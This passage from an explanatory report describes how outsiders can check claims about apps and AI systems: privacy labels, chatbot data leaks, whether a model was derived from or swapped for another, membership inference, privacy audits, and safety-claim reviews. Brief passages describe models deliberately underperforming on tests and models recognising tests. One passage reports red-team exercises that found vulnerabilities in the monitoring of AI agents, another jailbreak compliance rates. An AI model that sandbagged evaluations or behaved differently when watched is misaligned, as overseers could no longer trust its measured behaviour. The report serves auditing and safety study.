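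Results from studies that record traffic also vary. Lin and colleagues cite one that found undeclared data in 16 per cent of 1,687 iPhone apps, while Silva and colleagues cite another that found misleading labels on 81 per cent of nearly 5,000 Android apps. The choice of apps, the time spent in each one and the definition of a mismatch can change the result. Even a rate of 16 per cent is too high for a buyer to rely on an unchecked label.

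### Mistake or concealment

The best evidence on why labels are wrong comes from developers. For *Unpacking Privacy Labels*, Khandelwal and colleagues emailed developers of popular Android apps whose labels looked odd or had changed. They received 889 usable replies and analysed 225 in detail.

Many of the developers had misunderstood the form. One had declared no data collection, explaining that the app collected only anonymous analytics through Google's Firebase. Another company's administrator, who was not a native English speaker, had ticked the wrong box because of the word "ephemerally". Others did not know what data the libraries in their apps collected. Lin and colleagues summarise interviews with 12 iPhone developers that found similar confusion about libraries and about the meaning of "linked to you".

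Some developers knowingly gave wrong answers but were not hiding anything. One declared data collection that did not happen because otherwise "Google would not publish my app". Another thought it "safe to declare all possible data". Among developers who told the researchers by email that they collected no data, 41 per cent had declared collection on the form. Some of them may have correctly declared a library's collection on the form and described only their own in the email. A developer who wanted to conceal collection, however, would have no reason to over-declare.

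Library makers cause some of the errors. Xiao and colleagues examined the advice that 18 of them gave developers on filling in Apple's form, and found that 14 gave incomplete, wrong or vague advice. AppsFlyer, an analytics company, told developers that it collected only approximate location, but the researchers saw precise coordinates going to its servers. A developer who followed AppsFlyer's advice would have published a false label in good faith.

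Other cases are harder to excuse. An app for members of a trade union sent their social security numbers to OneSignal, a messaging service, without declaring it. OneSignal receives such information only if the developer writes code to send it, so the developer could hardly blame a hidden feature of OneSignal's library. Still, the developer may have forgotten the code or believed that sharing data with a messaging supplier didn't have to be declared.

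Deception is probably more common than the emails suggest, since a developer who is hiding something has little reason to answer a researcher. The emails show that misunderstanding is common, so a registry should ask for a correction before it accuses anyone. Proving concealment usually requires internal messages or evidence that the company kept the false answer after a warning. Regulators can sometimes demand such records, but researchers can't.

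### Chatbots, GPTs and agents

Researchers have begun to apply the same checks to AI products. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2025) studied GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that anyone can build. Some GPTs include Actions, which connect them to outside services. An Action's developer writes a specification describing each piece of information the service needs, which the language model uses to determine what to send.

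The researchers collected 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 Actions in May 2024. They used a language model to sort the information each Action requested into 145 types, then looked for those types in its privacy policy. Only 5.8 per cent of Actions clearly disclosed all the data they collected, though nearly half clearly disclosed more than half of it. OpenAI prohibits asking for passwords or other security credentials, but 9.1 per cent of GPTs included an Action that did so.

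The policies of the remaining 94 per cent of Actions were not necessarily false, because a policy could cover the data in vague terms, which the researchers treated as consistent but not clear. The check still has an advantage over comparing an app's label with its policy, because the specification is part of the working product. An Action whose specification includes an email address field will probably receive one, but the researchers did not record what the Actions received in use.

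*On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2024) reports that 1,366 of 786,036 AI apps in six stores collected sensitive personal information in violation of their own privacy policies. That is under 0.2 per cent, but the researchers had specifications of outside services for only 5,498 apps, so the low share is weak evidence about the others.

In April 2026, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues opened accounts on 20 popular chatbot websites and typed "pregnancy test near me" into each (*Tracking Conversations*, 2026). They captured the browser's traffic and searched it for the question, the reply, the conversation's web address and the account holder's name and email, including encoded versions. Seventeen of the 20 sites sent information to at least one other company, and fifteen sent the conversation's web address or identifier.

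Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn went further and sent readable parts of the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, a service that lets website owners replay visitors' sessions. All three privacy policies name some recipients of data but leave out Clarity. This is stronger evidence than a mismatch between two documents, because the researchers could read the text in the traffic. It still doesn't show intent, since session-recording tools copy whatever is on the page unless the website hides it.

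Jazlan and colleagues also tested private modes on the chatbots that had them, and saw no conversation text or identity going to other companies. They used a single question in one browser, so other features might behave differently. They also could not track data that a chatbot company passed on from its own servers. For example, ChatGPT's site sent analytics data to an address on its own domain, in a format associated with two outside suppliers, but they could not tell from the browser traffic whether those suppliers received it.

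Agents, which carry out tasks with a user's files and accounts, need a further check because they can read private information without mentioning it. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) tested ten agents for what they take in as well as what they disclose, and found that marking information as private did not reliably stop leaks. A buyer could run a similar test by giving an agent invented files and logging which ones it opened. With a tool server, a program that connects agents to outside services, the buyer could also log each request the agent sent. The buyer still could not see what the server's operator did with the information afterwards.

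### Testing "we do not train on your data"

Tarn's promise to keep customers' data out of training combines several claims. The insurer can test some of them from its own office, but it needs Tarn's records to check the most important ones.

| Part of the promise | What an outsider can do | What needs internal records |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations do not go to other companies | Record the browser's traffic | Transfers from Tarn's servers |
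| Training is off by default | Open a new account and read the settings and contract | Whether the training software obeys the setting |
| Tarn deletes old conversations | Check that they disappear from the account | Storage and backup records |
| No conversation enters a training set | Plant a distinctive phrase and look for it later | Dataset lists, training logs and access records |
| Tarn's suppliers do not train on the data | Read the suppliers' published terms | Tarn's contracts and the suppliers' own logs |

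The outside tests can show that Tarn broke its promise, but they cannot confirm compliance. Tarn's September training used conversations already on its servers, so the insurer's browser traffic would have looked the same before and after the training. The account setting might also have stayed at "off", because an engineer can bypass it by copying a database by hand.

Suppliers complicate the promise further. Wu and colleagues note that OpenAI's deletion controls may not cover information that a GPT has already sent to an outside service. Similarly, Tarn could keep its own promise while a supplier that analyses its support conversations trains a model on a copy of them.

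An auditor with internal access would start with a list of every model Tarn trained or tuned, then trace the files that went into each one and check who had copied data from the conversation store. To check a claim that Tarn used differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a model can reveal about any one person, the auditor would also need records of the training run. Because Tarn controls both the list and the logs, the auditor should compare them with records from the cloud provider that rents computers to Tarn. Tarn would need to explain a large charge for AI chips in September with no matching entry on its list.

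## Checking claims about training data and model identity

If the model that Tarn, the invented chatbot company, adopted in September comes with no list of training datasets, an auditor has to examine the model itself. How much the auditor can learn depends on whether they can only send it questions, can inspect its weights (the numbers it learned in training), or can also see the training records.

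| Claim | Usual test | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| This model was not built on another | Compare the two models' weights or answers | Weights, or outputs only for a weaker test |
| The service runs the model it names | Compare its answers with those of a trusted copy | Outputs only, plus the trusted copy |
| This dataset was not used | Look for signs that the model has seen the text | Outputs, preferably with word probabilities |
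| Training protected individuals' privacy | Add test records and try to detect them afterwards | A part in the training run |

### Whether one model was built on another

A developer may want to hide that it adapted somebody else's model, perhaps because the model's licence is restrictive or a grant requires original work. Naming a base model on Hugging Face is optional, and Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA* that nobody verifies what developers enter.

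The best tests of whether one model was derived from another compare their weights. A developer who trains a model from scratch starts with random weights, while one who fine-tunes an existing model starts with that model's weights and usually changes them only slightly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to build a test with a known error rate. Each layer of a model contains many hidden units, which can be reordered without changing the model's answers. If two models were trained separately, the order of the units in one is unrelated to the order in the other. The auditor measures how similar the two models are, then repeats the measurement many times, say 999, each time after randomly shuffling the units of one model. If the original order gives a closer match than every shuffled one, the p-value, which is the probability of such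 a result for unrelated models, is 1 in 1,000.

Zhu and colleagues tried this approach on 21 models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2, or 210 pairs. They identified all 69 related pairs, including those involving Llemma, whose developers had trained Llama 2 on a further 750 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A copier could defeat the test by shuffling the units before releasing the model, so the researchers built another version that first matches up the two models' units. This version has no exact error rate, but its score was close to zero for every related pair they tried and behaved like an ordinary p-value on 141 unrelated pairs.

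Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can do this kind of check in about two minutes on a laptop, by sampling 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that might fill 15 gigabytes. In a test on 15 real models, it found the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one to find, and made no false matches in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. These results are good, but the test was small. Zero errors in 107 comparisons is compatible with an actual false positive rate of nearly 3 per cent, and the tool's database has 37 candidate parents, so even a small error rate has many chances to produce a false match.

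None of these tests can detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent because its weights started from different random numbers. Tarn's supplier could therefore copy a competitor's behaviour by training on its answers to millions of questions and still pass their test.

Recent disputes show why a similarity score should be compared with scores for unrelated models. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight statistics from Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied copying. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the number for days until somebody compared it with scores for unrelated pairs of models, which ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

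In January 2026 the head of Sionic AI claimed that another Korean company, Upstage, had derived its Solar Open 100B from a Chinese model. The evidence was that the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which keep the values inside a network in a stable range, were 96.8 per cent similar. Upstage was taking part in a government programme that requires training from random starting weights. KoreaTechDesk reports that Upstage presented its training logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) at a public session the next day. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, fairly objected that these parameters look alike in most models of this kind. According to Digital Today, he also argued that because LayerNorm makes up about 0.0004 per cent of Solar Open, the other 99.9996 per cent is completely different. That doesn't follow, because comparing LayerNorm can't show whether the other weights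 differ. The training record was much better evidence, and Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reported that the dispute ended after Upstage disclosed it.

An auditor who can't see a model's weights can test whether it was derived from another model by comparing their outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends random prompts to both models and counts how often they produce the same next token. The test reports a match if the suspect model agrees with its supposed parent significantly more often than with a set of unrelated models. On more than 600 small models, 90 to 95 per cent of the reported matches were correct, and the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the true ones. The paper assumes that nobody is trying to evade the test.

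Comparing models' answers can suggest a connection that doesn't exist or miss one that does. Writer, an American company, sells Palmyra X5 as its own model, but *One Token Is Enough* (2026) found its answers as close to those of Alibaba's open Qwen3 235B as two samples from one model usually are. This is good evidence of a connection, though similar training data or distillation might also produce it. The same study found that an Nvidia model openly derived from Llama 3.3 was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model, apparently because Nvidia's later training had erased its resemblance to Llama.

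A developer that recorded the random order of its training data can also test whether a rival's model was built from its own. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes the test, which relies on the tendency of models to remember later material better. If the rival's model also better remembers material from later in the developer's order, it was probably built from the developer's model. The test gives exact p-values, but it needs either a great deal of text from the rival's model or retraining several models. An outsider could repeat it only if the developer disclosed at least part of the order.

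### Whether a service runs the model it names

Customers who use a model through an online interface cannot see its weights. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) describes the model name in such a service as a claim rather than an attestation, because the customer receives only an answer and whatever details the provider chooses to send. A provider can save money by substituting a smaller model or by quantizing the named one (storing its weights with less precision).

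Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced the standard check, a two-sample test. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then counts how often pairs of answers have the same token or character in the same position. The test combines three averages:

distance = similarity within the trusted answers + similarity within the service's answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets

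If both sets come from the same model, the distance should be near zero. To see how large it could be by chance, the auditor mixes the answers, divides them at random into two new sets and recalculates the distance, perhaps a thousand times. Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services running Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 of them differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The 11 providers had not necessarily swapped the model, because quantization or a badly implemented setting can also change the answers.

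Two audits from 2026 found very different failure rates. One, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 in places where the developer does not sell them. It used a fingerprinting program that compares a service's answers with those of known models and picks the closest match. Of 24 services from three resellers, 11 failed this check. Two that claimed to offer GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 per cent through Google and about 37 per cent through the resellers. But two services sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash looked like the newer 2.5 version, so not every mismatch suggests a cheaper substitute.

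*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) audited 96 services on OpenRouter, a marketplace that discloses which provider handles each request. The method uses requests with one-word answers, such as "Name a smell". Models often give the same answer, but a model that gives "petrichor" when most give "lavender" tends to give it again. Forty answers identified the right model out of 94 in 92.5 per cent of trials. In the audit, which cost $7.20 in total, 92 of the 96 services matched the model they named.

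One of the other four sold Google's Gemma 4 as Llama 4 Maverick. The evidence is unusually strong because three of Parikh's checks pointed to Gemma. The service's one-word answers matched Gemma's, it usually identified itself as Gemma when asked, and it billed three test messages at 20, 43 and 24 tokens, as providers of Gemma did. Genuine Maverick services billed 15, 40 and 21. The provider replied that it was running Meta's official release but did not explain the token counts, and within a week the service had disappeared from OpenRouter. Another mismatch was probably the right model with its reasoning mode switched off, and two remain unexplained.

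Eleven failures out of 24 among unofficial resellers and one confirmed substitution out of 96 among listed providers are consistent, because these are different markets. Neither figure applies to a company like Tarn, which builds a product on top of a model. If Tarn has tuned the model itself, nobody outside the company has a trusted copy to compare against. But the insurer that buys the chatbot could save a few hundred answers in March and use them as the reference in October. The test would probably detect the September swap, but it wouldn't identify the new model and might also flag a change in instructions.

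### False alarms and partial swaps

Providers often add their own instructions, called a system prompt, before the customer's message, which changes the answers but not the model. In Zhang and colleagues' trials on services they had built themselves, the two-sample test wrongly flagged honest services 4.67 per cent of the time and missed 18.67 per cent of substitutions. The fingerprinting program's rates were 3 and 5 per cent respectively. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two-sample test had a false positive rate of 67 per cent on five honest models with added system prompts. The method from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which ranks each answer among those from a trusted copy, was wrong 53 per cent of the time. A laboratory error rate is therefore a poor guide unless the auditor has tried the test on honest services with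 ordinary variations.

Wang and colleagues avoid most of the problem by offering a model several equivalent tools, such as three calendars with different names, and recording which it chooses. System prompts seldom alter these preferences, so the false positive rate was only 7 per cent, and the test still distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. It works only for models that can call tools. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, describe a cheaper test in which the model chooses among letters, numbers or colours, at a cost of less than five cents for 250 requests. But they found that changing the settings alone could make some models fail, so a low p-value shows that a service behaves differently, but not why.

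A provider might also substitute a different model for only some of its answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual answers that the named model would be very unlikely to write, after allowing for differences in settings that affect all the answers. Across 26 honest services, it raised false alarms at most 6.9 per cent of the time. The company also simulated providers that swapped the model for a tenth of requests. With 200 requests per audit, the method caught them at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. In one of the other three, the substitute was the previous version of the same model, and the method never caught it. The auditor needs the named model's weights, so this method cannot check a closed model.

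Quantized copies are even harder to detect. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained programs to distinguish text written by quantized models from text written by the originals, but the programs were only around 50 per cent accurate, no better than guessing. The paper also found that the two-sample test detected quantization of smaller models less than 20 per cent of the time, although Gao and colleagues had reported a median of 77 per cent for a range of changes that included quantization. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that the result depends on both the model and the questions, which may explain part of the disagreement.

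Auditors can detect changes to a model much better if the service returns each token's probability along with the text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that these probabilities reveal changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning, but only 23 per cent of the reachable OpenRouter services supplied them. A dishonest provider could recognise an audit and send the auditor's questions to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues warn that fixed benchmark questions make this easy, so an auditor should mix test questions with ordinary traffic and keep some of them secret.

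### Whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference means guessing whether a particular text was in a model's training data. In the simplest version, the auditor calculates the probability the model gives to each token of the text. Models usually give slightly higher probabilities to text they were trained on, so the auditor flags any text that scores above a chosen threshold.

Large language models often respond almost the same way to texts from their training set as to other texts, because they may process a training text only once among trillions of tokens. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes et al., 2025) tested one of the strongest known methods for telling the two apart on models of up to a billion parameters, using many comparison models trained for the purpose. In practical settings, the method's AUC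 stayed below 0.7. AUC is the probability that a text from the training set scores higher than one from outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An outside auditor usually can't afford to train the comparison models and would probably do worse.

A high score is weak evidence unless the auditor knows how often unseen texts score as highly. Suppose the insurer tests 1,000 of its support conversations and the method flags 50. If the false positive rate is 5 per cent, the insurer should expect about 50 flags even if Tarn used none of the conversations. If the rate is 0.1 per cent, it should expect about one, so 50 would be strong evidence that Tarn used some of them.

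Measuring the false positive rate directly would require a copy of Tarn's model trained without the conversations, and no such copy exists. The usual substitute is a set of similar texts that the model can't have seen, such as conversations from after its release. But these mention new products and prices, and the model may assign them lower probability for that reason alone. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2025) argues that this problem undermines most attempts to use membership inference as proof, including in copyright disputes.

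They recommend planting random text, which solves the problem because the auditor decides by chance what the model could have seen. The insurer could write 1,000 random phrases of the same form, pick one at random to put in some of its support conversations, and keep the other 999 secret. After Tarn's next update, the insurer checks how much probability the chatbot gives each phrase. If Tarn never trained on the conversations, the planted phrase is no different from the others, so it has exactly a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking as the most probable. The insurer doesn't need a copy of Tarn's model or any assumptions about how it works.

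Several weaker signals can add up to the same strength. For each of ten conversations, the insurer might toss a coin to decide which of two phrases to include. If the model later favors the planted phrase all ten times, the probability of that by chance is 1 in 1,024.

The insurer must plant markers before training starts, so it can't use them to settle a dispute about older data. A phrase that appears once may leave no detectable trace, but software that deletes duplicates may remove a phrase that appears a hundred times. If Tarn's chatbot returns only text, the insurer has to check whether it completes the phrase, which is a much less sensitive test. A positive result also doesn't show whether Tarn or one of its suppliers did the training.

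### Auditing a privacy guarantee

Some developers claim that they trained with differential privacy, and they state the strength of the guarantee with two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). If two training runs differ only in whether one person's record was included, the probability of any result an observer might see in one run is at most e^ε times its probability in the other, plus δ. Developers normally set δ close to zero, so a small ε means that including someone's record makes little difference. The factor e^ε is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and nearly 3,000 when ε is 8.

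This definition limits how well membership inference can work. Suppose an auditor prepares test records, includes half of them in training at random, and then tries to pick out the included ones. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of included records the auditor flags, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of left-out records the auditor flags by mistake. If the guarantee holds, then

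TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

and rearranging this gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

If TPR is 0.10, FPR is 0.01 and δ is near zero, ε must be at least ln(10), or about 2.3. That contradicts a declared ε of 1, which would allow a TPR of only about 0.027 at this FPR.

The calculation cannot confirm a declaration. If the auditor had flagged only 2 per cent of the included records, the lower limit would be ln(2), or 0.7. The true ε might still be 5, and a better method might have revealed this. Privacy claims therefore depend on a mathematical proof about the training procedure and on evidence that the developer's software followed it. Audits are good at finding bugs in that software.

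The rates are also estimated from a limited number of records, so the auditor should use the lower end of the confidence interval for TPR and the upper end for FPR. The table uses ordinary 95 per cent intervals for each rate and sets δ to zero.

| Records included and left out | Correct flags | False flags | Simple estimate of ε | ε is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 10 | 1 | 2.3 | 0 |
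| 1,000 and 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 and 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

With 100 records of each kind, the audit provides no evidence against a declared ε of 1, even though the simple estimate is the same as with 10,000. The auditor must also fix the threshold before looking at these results. These intervals assume independent trials, which strictly requires a separate training run for each record. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) gives a valid calculation for many records in a single run, which made audits of large models practical.

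An audit's results depend heavily on its choice of test records. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) designed records that a language model remembers unusually well. On a small Qwen model, they detected 49.6 per cent of these records at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, compared with 4.2 per cent for earlier designs. When they audited a model trained with a guaranteed ε of 4, they could show only that ε was at least about 1. A developer's guarantee can be accurate despite such a gap, because it covers the worst possible case and the audit tried only one kind of attack.

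The insurer could not run this audit alone, because Tarn would have to let the auditor add records to the training data. The insurer should also ask what counts as one record. If Tarn's guarantee covers a single conversation, a customer with 50 conversations could face a privacy loss of up to 50 times the declared ε.

### Evidence made during training

To show that a dataset was not used, the developer needs to produce evidence during training. The easiest kind to produce is a signed log. The training software calculates a hash of each data file and of the finished model, adds the settings, and signs the list. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, which produces a signed AI bill of materials in this way. The hashes link specific files to a specific model, and anyone with the files can detect later changes. But whoever controls the training computer can give the logging software a false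 list or leave out a second round of training.

A proof-of-training-data protocol makes a false list of training data harder to maintain. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a version in which the developer commits to the data, their order, the code and a series of checkpoints. A verifier repeats the training between some of the checkpoints and checks whether the result matches. The verifier can also test whether each checkpoint is unusually good at predicting the data that supposedly came just before it. Upstage's logs and checkpoints were evidence of this general kind.

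The developer has to store the checkpoints and give the verifier its data, and the verifier needs enough computing power to repeat part of the run. Different chips also produce slightly different results, so the verifier has to accept small discrepancies. Researchers have exploited such tolerances to fake records for earlier protocols. Sampling can also miss data. If Tarn used the insurer's conversations in one stretch out of 1,000 and the verifier repeated 20 at random, it would miss that stretch 98 per cent of the time. The test on the checkpoints might still detect the conversations, but probably not if they were a small part of the data.

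Hardware attestation shifts some trust from the developer to the chip maker. Erfan and colleagues mention three systems that apply it to AI development, including AICert, which ties the hashes of the datasets and the training settings to the resulting model in a proof signed by secure hardware. Using the same technique while a model is running would settle most disputes about whether the provider has substituted a different one. Cai and colleagues favour it over purely mathematical proofs because it slows the computer down much less, but providers have to own suitable chips and agree to use them.

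The chips can be compromised. *TEE.fail* (2025) describes how researchers used equipment costing under $1,000 to record the traffic between a processor and its memory. They recovered signing keys from Intel's secure hardware and could forge its reports. The attack requires physical access to the server, so a cloud customer is protected from other customers but not from the company that owns the building. If Tarn attests to training on its own machines, it has the physical access needed to forge the reports.

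Zero-knowledge proofs do not rely on special chips. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights, similar to a hash, and supplies with each answer a mathematical proof that it came from those weights. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, but producing it is slow. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) cut the time to under 15 minutes for a language model with 13 billion parameters, which is impressive progress but still far too slow for a chatbot. Proving a whole training run would take much longer because it involves vastly more calculations. Known weaknesses are mostly programming mistakes, such as a checking program that omits a condition and so accepts a false proof.

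All four methods can link a model to a file, but none can show that the developer had a right to use the file. A developer could prove that it trained only on Books3, a collection of pirated books. Similarly, proof that Tarn used only a file called "support_data_v3" would not show whether the file contained the insurer's conversations. An auditor would have to open the file, check its hash and search it for them. If the auditor found none, that would be evidence that Tarn had not used them, as long as the proof covered every stage of training, including any by Tarn's supplier, and the model in the proof was the one answering customers.

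## Checking safety claims by outside testing and review

Even a complete record of how a developer built a model would not show how the model behaves. Suppose Tarn, the invented chatbot company, adds three safety claims to its registry entry: the chatbot refuses 98 per cent of harmful requests, Tarn tests every model before release, and the remaining risk to customers is low.

The first claim is a test result, and an outsider with access to the chatbot and the details of the test can repeat the test. The second describes a practice. Testing the chatbot today can't show what Tarn's staff did before they released it, so a checker needs dated records and interviews. The third is a judgement, and two careful people with the same evidence may disagree about it. A reviewer has to read Tarn's reasoning and decide whether the evidence supports it.

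### Repeating a refusal test

An outsider who wants to repeat Tarn's test needs the same version of the model. Tarn swapped its model in September without renaming the product, so a test in October would measure a different chatbot. The outsider also needs the same prompts, since a model that refuses a blunt request for a poison recipe may supply one if the user says it's for a novel. But if Tarn publishes the prompts, developers can train their models to refuse those prompts specifically. Tarn could publish half of them and give the rest to a tester in confidence.

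Language models choose their words partly at random, so Tarn must also state its sampling settings and how many times it tried each prompt. If the chatbot has an independent 2 per cent chance of complying each time someone sends the same harmful request, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 18 per cent after ten attempts and 87 per cent after 100.

A person or a program then has to grade the answers. A crude program that looks for "I'm sorry" would count an apology followed by full instructions as a refusal. Graders can also mistake refusals for harmful answers. If a grader does this with 2 per cent of refusals, a model that refuses everything will score 98 per cent instead of 100.

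Many products use filters separate from the model to screen requests and answers, and an outside tester needs to know whether those filters were on. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should also test versions without safeguards, to learn what could happen if the safeguards failed.

### How much 200 prompts can show

If Tarn used 200 prompts, 98 per cent means 196 refusals and four harmful answers. The standard error, which measures how much the rate would typically vary from one random set of prompts to another, is

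√(0.98 × 0.02 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.0099

or about one percentage point. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from 96.1 to 99.9 per cent. This shortcut works badly for rates so close to 100 per cent. An exact calculation gives 95.0 to 99.5 per cent, so the chatbot might answer one harmful request in 20 or only one in 180.

Suppose an outsider tries 200 new prompts of the same kind and gets 190 refusals, or 95 per cent. The three-point gap between this and Tarn's figure is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so chance could easily explain it. If both tests had used 2,000 prompts, the same gap would be more than five standard errors, and Tarn would need to explain it.

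Tarn can't get the same precision by running its 200 prompts ten times each. The extra runs would show how much the answers vary, but not how the chatbot handles other requests. The calculation also treats the prompts as a random sample of harmful requests. Nobody has a complete list to sample from, so the interval leaves out error from testing the wrong kinds of request.

### When outside tests give a different answer

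Safety tests are open to the same problems that caused a well-known disagreement over a mathematics score. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult benchmark. When the released model appeared in April 2025, Epoch AI, the research group behind the benchmark, measured about 10 per cent. OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model on a different set of problems, and its reported figure was its best result, obtained with a great deal of computing time. The lower score therefore didn't prove the December figure false, but a customer who relied on that figure would have expected too much of the released model.

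Government institutes also run their own tests. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round a model's training. The American models tested complied with 8 per cent. The agency had an obvious national interest in the result because DeepSeek is a Chinese competitor, but DeepSeek had published the model's weights, so others could repeat the test. The result did not contradict a comparable figure from DeepSeek. It does show that a buyer could learn little about how a model responds to a determined user from its refusal rate for plainly worded requests.

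Some outside evaluations rely heavily on information from the developer. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, assessed how well the model could do AI research. It worked mainly from material Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR also ran a small number of tests itself, with ten business days of access. Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. METR could examine far more results this way than it could have produced in ten days, but it did not independently repeat most of them.

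Even a test that outsiders run can depend on the developer's word. A model might underperform deliberately, or the developer might have trained it in a way that makes the results misleading. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2025) that OpenAI's answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

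### Checking a practice

To check Tarn's claim that it tests models before release, an auditor could ask for the test report, the hash of the tested model and the record of who approved the release. The report should predate the release, and the hash should match the model that customers received. The auditor could then interview the engineers separately and ask what happened the last time a model failed a test. If no model has ever failed and nobody can say what would happen if one did, the tests may have little influence on releases.

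Honest companies can also be wrong about their own practices. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report of the same name, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous material. The company had to revise its past assessment of risk from known chemical and biological weapons. An auditor who only asked staff whether the classifier was in place would have missed the gap, because the staff believed that it was.

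Attacking a safeguard is a better check than asking about it. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, describes two such exercises in 2026. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. In the other, a METR employee and a researcher from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, even though either company could truthfully have declared that it monitored its agents.

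### Scoring companies on their promises

Outsiders without access to company records can compare promises with public evidence. In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing before release, protecting their models from theft and earning public trust. Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned the commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and graded all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed.

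OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, but the average was just over half. The companies did worst on securing model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence. The company may have done nothing, or it may have strong security that it prefers not to describe. Secrecy is an especially plausible explanation for weight security, because a detailed account of the defences could help a thief. It is less convincing on other subjects, since a company can say that it tests for a danger without publishing the dangerous prompts. The scores are therefore a fair measure of how far the public can confirm that companies kept their promises, but they do not reliably show how many promises the companies broke.

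The wording of the commitments makes scoring even harder. The July 2023 version covered models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. A company could release many products without either version covering any of them.

Reviewers can also ask companies about what they have not published. For its safety index, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaigning non-profit, sent companies a questionnaire that covered their whistleblowing policies, among other subjects. If the answers are true, they can show whether a company has no policy or has one it has not published, but they are still self-attestations. A copy of the policy, or an account from an employee who had used it, would be better evidence.

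### Reviewing a judgement

A judgement that the remaining risk is low is hard to check because it combines test results, descriptions of practices and assumptions about the future. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes such a judgement about misalignment, the danger that a model will act on aims its developer did not intend. The report divides its argument into eight claims so that critics can challenge them one at a time.

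Anthropic claims that severe misalignment across a wide range of situations is "very unlikely" to exist without its knowledge. It supports this with four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training of the current models and direct tests of their behaviour. It judges that each argument on its own makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

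A reviewer should ask whether the four arguments are independent. If each halved the odds and none depended on the others, together they would cut the odds to a sixteenth. If they all relied on the same doubtful assumption, for example that models behave the same in tests as in real use, the reduction could be much smaller. Anthropic lists a related limitation, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

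Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could examine its argument but not check its evidence against the underlying records. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

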